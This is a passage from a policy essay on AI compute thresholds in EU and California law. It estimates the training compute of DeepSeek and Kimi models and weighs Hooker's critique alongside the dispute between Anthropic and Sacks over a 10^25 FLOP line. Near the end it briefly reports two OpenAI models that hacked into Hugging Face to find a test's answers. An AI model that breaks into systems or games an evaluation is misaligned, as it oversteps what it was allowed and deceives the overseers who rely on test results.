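That is a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of California's. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar figure, 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, from the model's design.

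The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training took 2.788 million H800 hours. Pre-training took 2.664 million of them, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, the total comes to $5.576 million. DeepSeek states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, though many people took it for the cost of developing the model. It also leaves out salaries, and because it is based on an assumed rent, it doesn't show what DeepSeek paid for its cluster of 2,048 chips. If final runs made up the same share of research computing at DeepSeek as at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the full computing bill was between $25 million and $58 million.

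DeepSeek could have crossed 10^25 FLOP with the hardware it already had. Pre-training took less than two months, and the same cluster would have needed about five and a half months to reach 10^25 and four and a half years to reach 10^26.

DeepSeek found that V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. By these estimates, V3 used about a tenth of the compute of models released only months earlier. Epoch inferred both figures from benchmark scores, a method that can easily overestimate compute by a factor of two, but even then V3 used about a fifth as much. If Epoch's estimate is right, the EU presumes that GPT-4o poses a systemic risk but doesn't presume the same of V3.

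DeepSeek and Moonshot have since released several larger models. The table estimates their compute from active parameters and tokens, which leaves out post-training.

| Model | Released | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |
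| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion, including K2's | 5.9 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | June 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | unknown | probably above 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was only 3% short of the EU's threshold before post-training, which also counts. About 3 × 10^23 FLOP of post-training would put it over. MiniMax spent three weeks on reinforcement learning for its M1 model with 512 H800s, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*. At 10% utilisation, which is realistic for reinforcement learning, that comes to about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a third of what DeepSeek would have needed. DeepSeek trained a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics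 and coding, and then merged them into one (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), so V4-Pro probably did cross the threshold. But the margin is far smaller than the 30% error that the Commission tolerates.

Kimi K3 is a clearer case. It uses 104 billion parameters per token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, so its training would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot had already trained K2, a much smaller model, on 15.5 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek trained each of its 2026 models on more than 30 trillion. If Moonshot used 33 trillion, as DeepSeek did for V4-Pro, K3 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost about $40 million in chip time. Reaching 10^26 would have taken 160 trillion tokens, several times what DeepSeek used for any of these models.

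By mid-2026, Moonshot had almost certainly crossed the EU's threshold, and DeepSeek probably had too. Neither appears to have come close to the American threshold.

### Do developers spend the savings on bigger runs?

Defenders of thresholds respond to the problem of efficient models by arguing that a developer with better algorithms will stay above the line, because it will spend the same money, or more, on a better model rather than build the same model for less.

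Moonshot's K3 has a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over K2, yet it uses more than three times as many parameters per token. This was deliberate, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. Moonshot argues in the technical report that open models had stalled at around a trillion parameters and would fall further behind closed ones unless developers scaled up pre-training again. Bank of America analysts, quoted by Tom's Hardware (2026), also credited K3's gains to both large-scale pre-training and new architecture. Scaling up was a change for Moonshot, which had been short of chips because of American export controls. Earlier in 2026 its president, Yutong Zhang, had said that "we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute", according to Fortune (2026).

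DeepSeek went the same way at first, with V4-Pro using about three times the compute of V3. But V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, took less than half the compute of V4-Pro. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), its untuned version roughly matches V4-Pro's in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and does 5% to 10% better on tests that DeepSeek had held back. Within about three months, the compute DeepSeek needed to reach a given level of ability had fallen from the edge of the EU's threshold to well below it. That is much faster than Epoch's range, though one pair of models from one company can't establish a rate, and DeepSeek credits part of the gain to better training data. V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek calls a starting point for further scaling, still trails the largest closed models on expert-level scientific tasks.

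The reply holds only for companies competing for the lead, where a rival that spends its savings on a larger run will overtake one that doesn't. Other companies want last year's abilities at a low price, and the market for those abilities is large. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, given enough time to reason, about matches GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both leading models in late 2025, on reasoning tasks. Training V4-Flash took a quarter of the compute needed to reach the EU's threshold. The leaders may well stay above the line indefinitely while models below it become as capable as the ones lawmakers had in mind when they drew it.

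### Which smaller developers end up covered

Cheaper chips and larger budgets are pushing smaller developers that want to compete near the frontier over the compute threshold. Moonshot, the newest example, will take on the EU's full set of duties despite its size if it puts K3 on the EU market. More companies will cross the threshold as the price of 10^25 FLOP falls.

Better algorithms help developers stay below the thresholds if they are content to be some months behind the frontier, and they do the same for public projects with fixed budgets. Apertus and A.X K2 are below both thresholds, and A.X K2's 512 chips would have needed about fourteen months to reach 10^25 FLOP. Companies that build on open models also benefit. Cursor used a Kimi model from before K3 to help build its coding agent, according to Fortune. Even if California counts the base model's compute toward Cursor's total, the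 base adds only about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, far below 10^26.

Large companies also benefit when a model falls below the threshold. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss took 2.1 million H100 hours, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*. Even if the chips had run at their full 16-bit speed, that would be only 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI is still a covered developer because of its other models, but the EU's heavier duties apply model by model, and the 10^25 FLOP presumption doesn't cover gpt-oss.

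A revenue test offsets only the effect of cheaper compute. California's test helps companies that can pay for a run of 10^26 FLOP but have less than $500 million in sales. Few companies are in that position, because the final run alone costs about $200 million. The test would matter much more at 10^25, where Z.ai, for example, would have only the lighter duties. But no revenue test can bring a capable model back under the rules once better algorithms have moved it below the line, such as an equivalent of V4.1-Flash that a company with billions in sales could train for about $9 million in chip time.

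## Objections to the thresholds and the dispute over lowering them

Some critics of compute thresholds think compute is a poor guide to danger at any threshold. Others accept compute as the measure but disagree about where to set the threshold. This second dispute became prominent in American AI policy in 2026, after Anthropic proposed a federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, replied that such a threshold would burden small companies and help rich ones.

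### Hooker's case against compute as a measure of risk

Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the fullest criticism of the method, concluded that existing thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". When she wrote it in July 2024, Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere. Cohere had a stake in the question because it trains language models on a smaller budget than OpenAI or Google. It made the same case to policymakers that month in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024).

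A threshold works only if more compute means more ability and more ability means more risk. Hooker thinks the link between compute and ability is weakening. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, does worse than Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion. Cohere's Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B, though it has under 5% as many parameters. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, the best scores from models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 39% to 77% in two years.

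These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem because they compare parameter counts, while the laws use training compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion. The usual formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Llama outperformed Falcon with a fifth of the compute, although it has less than a twentieth of the parameters. Both models are also well below 10^25 FLOP, the lower of the two thresholds, so neither threshold would have treated them differently. DeepSeek-V3, released five months after the essay, is better evidence for Hooker's argument than anything she had at the time, because it matched models that Epoch places above the EU's threshold.

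Hooker's explanation for the trend starts with data. Removing duplicates and low-value text lets a model learn as much from fewer tokens, which reduces the compute it needs. Architecture also affects how much compute a model needs. Developers train today's networks to minimise average error, which rare facts barely affect, so much of a large model's extra compute goes into learning a small part of the data. Hooker expects a more efficient architecture to disrupt the existing relationship between compute and ability, and she cites a precedent for sudden savings. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did it with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

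Developers can also improve a model after training by having it reason in steps, generate many answers and keep the best, search documents or use other software. These methods add little or nothing to the training compute total. Hooker gives the example of a model that can take in whole books at once. A user could give it sensitive biological data that was not in its training data. This objection has become stronger since she published it. Two months later, OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which do much of their computation while answering.

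Ability is also an imperfect guide to risk. A model with thorough safety training can have the same compute total as one with none. Larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but these harms appear far below 10^25 FLOP. Hooker infers that the thresholds must be aimed at future dangers, and she wants governments to say which ones. She found no published reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Justifying a number would require predicting how much compute produces a dangerous ability, but scaling laws reliably predict only a model's average error on text. Some abilities, such as writing code, improve steadily with compute, but others improve erratically, and researchers often fit scaling curves to fewer than 100 models.

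### Problems with the count itself

Hooker also objected that no law explained how to count compute. The European Commission's guidelines have since filled some of those gaps by specifying how to treat low-precision arithmetic and models that one company builds on another's. She also asked whether to count all the "experts" in a model that uses only a few of them to process each token. A total of the operations actually performed already includes the training of every expert, because each one adds to the total whenever it processes a token.

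Other gaps are still open. Several models that are each below the line can work together as a team of agents and do more than any of them could alone. A single line also suits some kinds of model better than others. Models that serve many languages need extra compute for each one, so a threshold penalises them for it. (Cohere For AI built such models.)

Setting separate thresholds for separate fields also causes problems. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which Trump has since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for most models and 10^23 FLOP for those trained mainly on biological sequences. One biological model, xTrimoPGLM, soon exceeded the lower threshold by a factor of six but did not seem any more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of its training data.

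### How far the first-filter reply answers her

Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold only selects models for closer examination. This is a good defence when a harmless model exceeds the threshold, provided the developer can be released from the duties once tests show that the model is harmless. The EU makes that release hard to get.

The reply is much weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because later tests can't correct the first filter's mistakes if they are never applied to the models it let through. Hooker worries mainly about these models. To answer that worry, defenders must also claim that dangerous abilities will appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the leading language models had "consistently been those trained with the most compute", even if some small models beat some large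 ones. If so, regulators at least get early warning from the leading models. But if a model below the threshold had the same abilities a year later, its developer would still have no legal duty to guard against them.

Heim and Koessler accept part of this. They regard thresholds based on tested abilities as a supplement to compute thresholds, and they call effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, a highly promising measure. A threshold based on effective compute would cover the efficient models that a count of training FLOP misses, along with more of the small companies that make them.

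Hooker has since made a stronger claim in an essay called *On the slow death of scaling*. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026), the essay relies on the same pairs of small and large models and the same limits of scaling laws. The essay's title overstates what those comparisons can show. More compute still makes models more capable, as Moonshot's gains from scaling up Kimi K3 suggest. Hooker's case against thresholds depends only on the weaker claim that the capability developers can get from a fixed amount of compute increases every year.

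### Leading models below 10^26

In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He gave no figures for individual models, so outsiders can't tell whether they were just under the American threshold or far below it.

This is the strongest evidence yet against a line at 10^26. California's SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models above its threshold, so it probably required none for most of the year's new Claude models. The law counts compute cumulatively, which could change that for some of them if McCandlish counted differently. Anthropic is still a covered developer if it has trained even one model above the line, and its revenue puts it in the tier with heavier obligations. But legislators chose 10^26 to separate the most advanced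 models from the rest, and some of the most advanced models now fall below it.

The first-filter argument is stronger at 10^25 FLOP. No public estimate puts a model that led the field in 2026 below that threshold, and even DeepSeek's efficient V4.1-Flash has not matched the largest closed models.

Recent incidents have also exposed gaps in California's law, though a lower compute line would not close all of them. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. They were looking for the answers to a test, according to a California Assembly analysis, and took 17,600 hacking actions in about four days. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that, according to state officials, the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That threshold mainly concerns harm.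 SB 53 requires a loss of control to be reported only if it kills or injures someone, so moving the compute line to 10^25 would probably have made no difference.

California's Government Operations Agency published its proposals in November in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. They include independent testing throughout a model's development and a state power to order an immediate shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The governor's announcement also promises baseline standards for "all AI developers". If legislators took that literally, the standards would apply to small companies regardless of their compute or revenue, which would affect smaller developers far more than lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP.

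### Anthropic's proposal and Sacks's objection

Anthropic (2026) proposed the lower line in June, in a framework written mainly for the federal government. Its duties would apply to a company that meets both of these conditions:

- It develops models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to train.
- It earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

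Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the same conditions in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The proposed duties go well beyond California's. A covered developer would have to publish a risk report every six months, hire an independent evaluator, run a security programme and test it with simulated attacks.

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft of Anthropic's bill (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, 2026). Sacks responded on X that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November he added that small firms would struggle with costs that rich laboratories could absorb (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs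 AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). Safety advocates, by contrast, objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

Sacks would be right about a 10^25 threshold with no size conditions, like the EU's. His claim doesn't fit the conditions Anthropic published in June, though the revised bill could have different ones. A company with more than $500 million in AI revenue is not a smaller developer by California's measure, so Anthropic's conditions could reach a smaller developer only if it spends over $1 billion a year on research and development. Z.ai would have been exempt because its revenue and its spending on research computing were both far below these limits. Moonshot's $500 million funding round would cover only half a year of spending at the $1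 billion level.

The spending test is also high compared with the cost of a training run. If a company spent the whole $1 billion on computing, and final training runs took the share that Denain and Wu found, it would have $100 million to $230 million for those runs, about the cost of a single run at 10^26 FLOP. The test therefore excludes most companies that could not afford to cross the current American threshold anyway. It does cover a laboratory that has billions from investors but no product to sell, which California counts as small.

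Sacks has a better argument about what will happen "eventually." As chips get cheaper, the compute condition will exclude fewer companies, and exemptions will depend almost entirely on the size conditions. More software companies will pass $500 million in AI revenue as they add AI to their products. Many of them could be covered after fine-tuning an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 if the law also counted the original developer's compute. Anthropic also wants a government agency to review the conditions at least once a year, and a review could tighten them. Even so, the companies caught by the revenue test would be large businesses, and a bill could exclude most of them by saying that fine-tuning someone else's model does not count.

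His point about competition also depends on who is exempt. Fixed costs weigh more on a small company, but an exempt company doesn't pay them, and its larger rivals do. Amodei said in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to write proposals that slow the frontier companies and help smaller competitors, according to Fortune (2026). Companies just below $500 million have the most reason to worry, because they would take on all the duties at once as they grew. Phasing the duties in would help them.

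Sacks prefers product liability to a system of government approval (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Product liability lets people harmed by a product sue its maker. It would spare small developers the paperwork, but it usually has no exemption for small companies, and one large judgment could bankrupt a start-up that would have been exempt under Anthropic's conditions.

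### Is the frontier at 10^27?

Sacks argues in part that 10^25 FLOP is about one hundredth of the compute used for the leading models, which he puts at roughly 10^27. That is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's statement. If some Claude models advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold. The largest training run with a public estimate, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

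Both men could be right about different models. McCandlish said "most", so some Claude models could be larger, and other companies may have secret runs near 10^27. But Sacks's figure can describe only the very largest runs, and a law that used it as the threshold would cover no model with a public compute estimate.

### Congress has not settled on a line

CSIS found that bills in the United States have often combined a high compute threshold, modelled on Biden's order, with a test of training cost or revenue. Congress had enacted no such law by early December 2026, so state laws still set the only binding American thresholds. A draft bill in June would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Depending on its final terms, a law like that could remove both California's compute threshold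 and its revenue test, and smaller developers would then depend on whatever exemption Congress wrote.

OpenAI has also published a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticises it for describing the override of state law in far more detail than its threshold definitions. The definitions matter more to a small company because they determine whether it has any duties.

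### Moving or replacing the line

Governments can change their thresholds, some more quickly than others. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. In California, the first recommendations from the Department of Technology's yearly review are due by 1 January 2027, and any change then requires the legislature to act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, recommends that governments be ready to replace compute as the measure as well as change the number.

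Raising the threshold is the most direct way to help small companies. At 10^26 FLOP, the EU's presumption would no longer apply to any known model from Mistral, Inflection, Z.ai or Moonshot. But it would also stop applying to most of the 2026 Claude models and to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which is a large loss of coverage for the sake of exempting a handful of companies.

A relative threshold, such as Kumar and Manning's one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, exempts the same small companies and covers more of the leading ones. But it depends on a single figure that one company may keep secret. If a company has secretly reached 10^27 FLOP, the threshold should be 10^26, twice the level implied by Grok 4, and most of the 2026 Claude models would fall below it because a rival used more compute. Small developers would also need the regulator to publish the threshold well before they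 start training.

Hooker's version would cover the top 5% to 10% of each year's models, ranked by an index that combines compute with tests of specific dangers and of general quality. Where the threshold falls depends heavily on which models are ranked. Epoch knew of 324 models above 10^23 FLOP. The top tenth of these by compute is 32 models, almost exactly as many as Epoch lists above 10^25, so on that basis her threshold would have been close to the EU's. If regulators also ranked the thousands of smaller models, the threshold would be much lower and cover many more small developers.

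California legislators are considering a bill with a simpler relative rule. It would limit how much computing power the five fastest-moving laboratories devote to AI that improves itself (Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*). Under such a rule, small developers could be nearly certain that they are exempt as long as five companies stay ahead of them.

A revenue or spending test protects small companies wherever the compute threshold is set, which makes a lower threshold practical. But it also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. SB 53's findings, archived in ETO's *California SB 53* (2025), state that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. A proposed ballot measure, the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses broader measures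 of size, including a valuation above $10 billion and more than $1 billion raised for AI, and adds a separate test of what the company's systems can do.

Capability tests are the only remedy here that deals directly with dangerous models from small companies, so they protect small developers least. Anthropic expects that such a test may become necessary as the compute needed for dangerous models falls. The cost to small developers depends on who does the testing. If every developer had to prove that its model was below the capability threshold, a start-up would pay for specialist biological and cyber evaluations even if its model turned out to be exempt. Under the EU's power to designate individual models below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission has to act first. Few small companies would then have to pay, but the Commission would have to find the dangerous models itself, possibly after their release.
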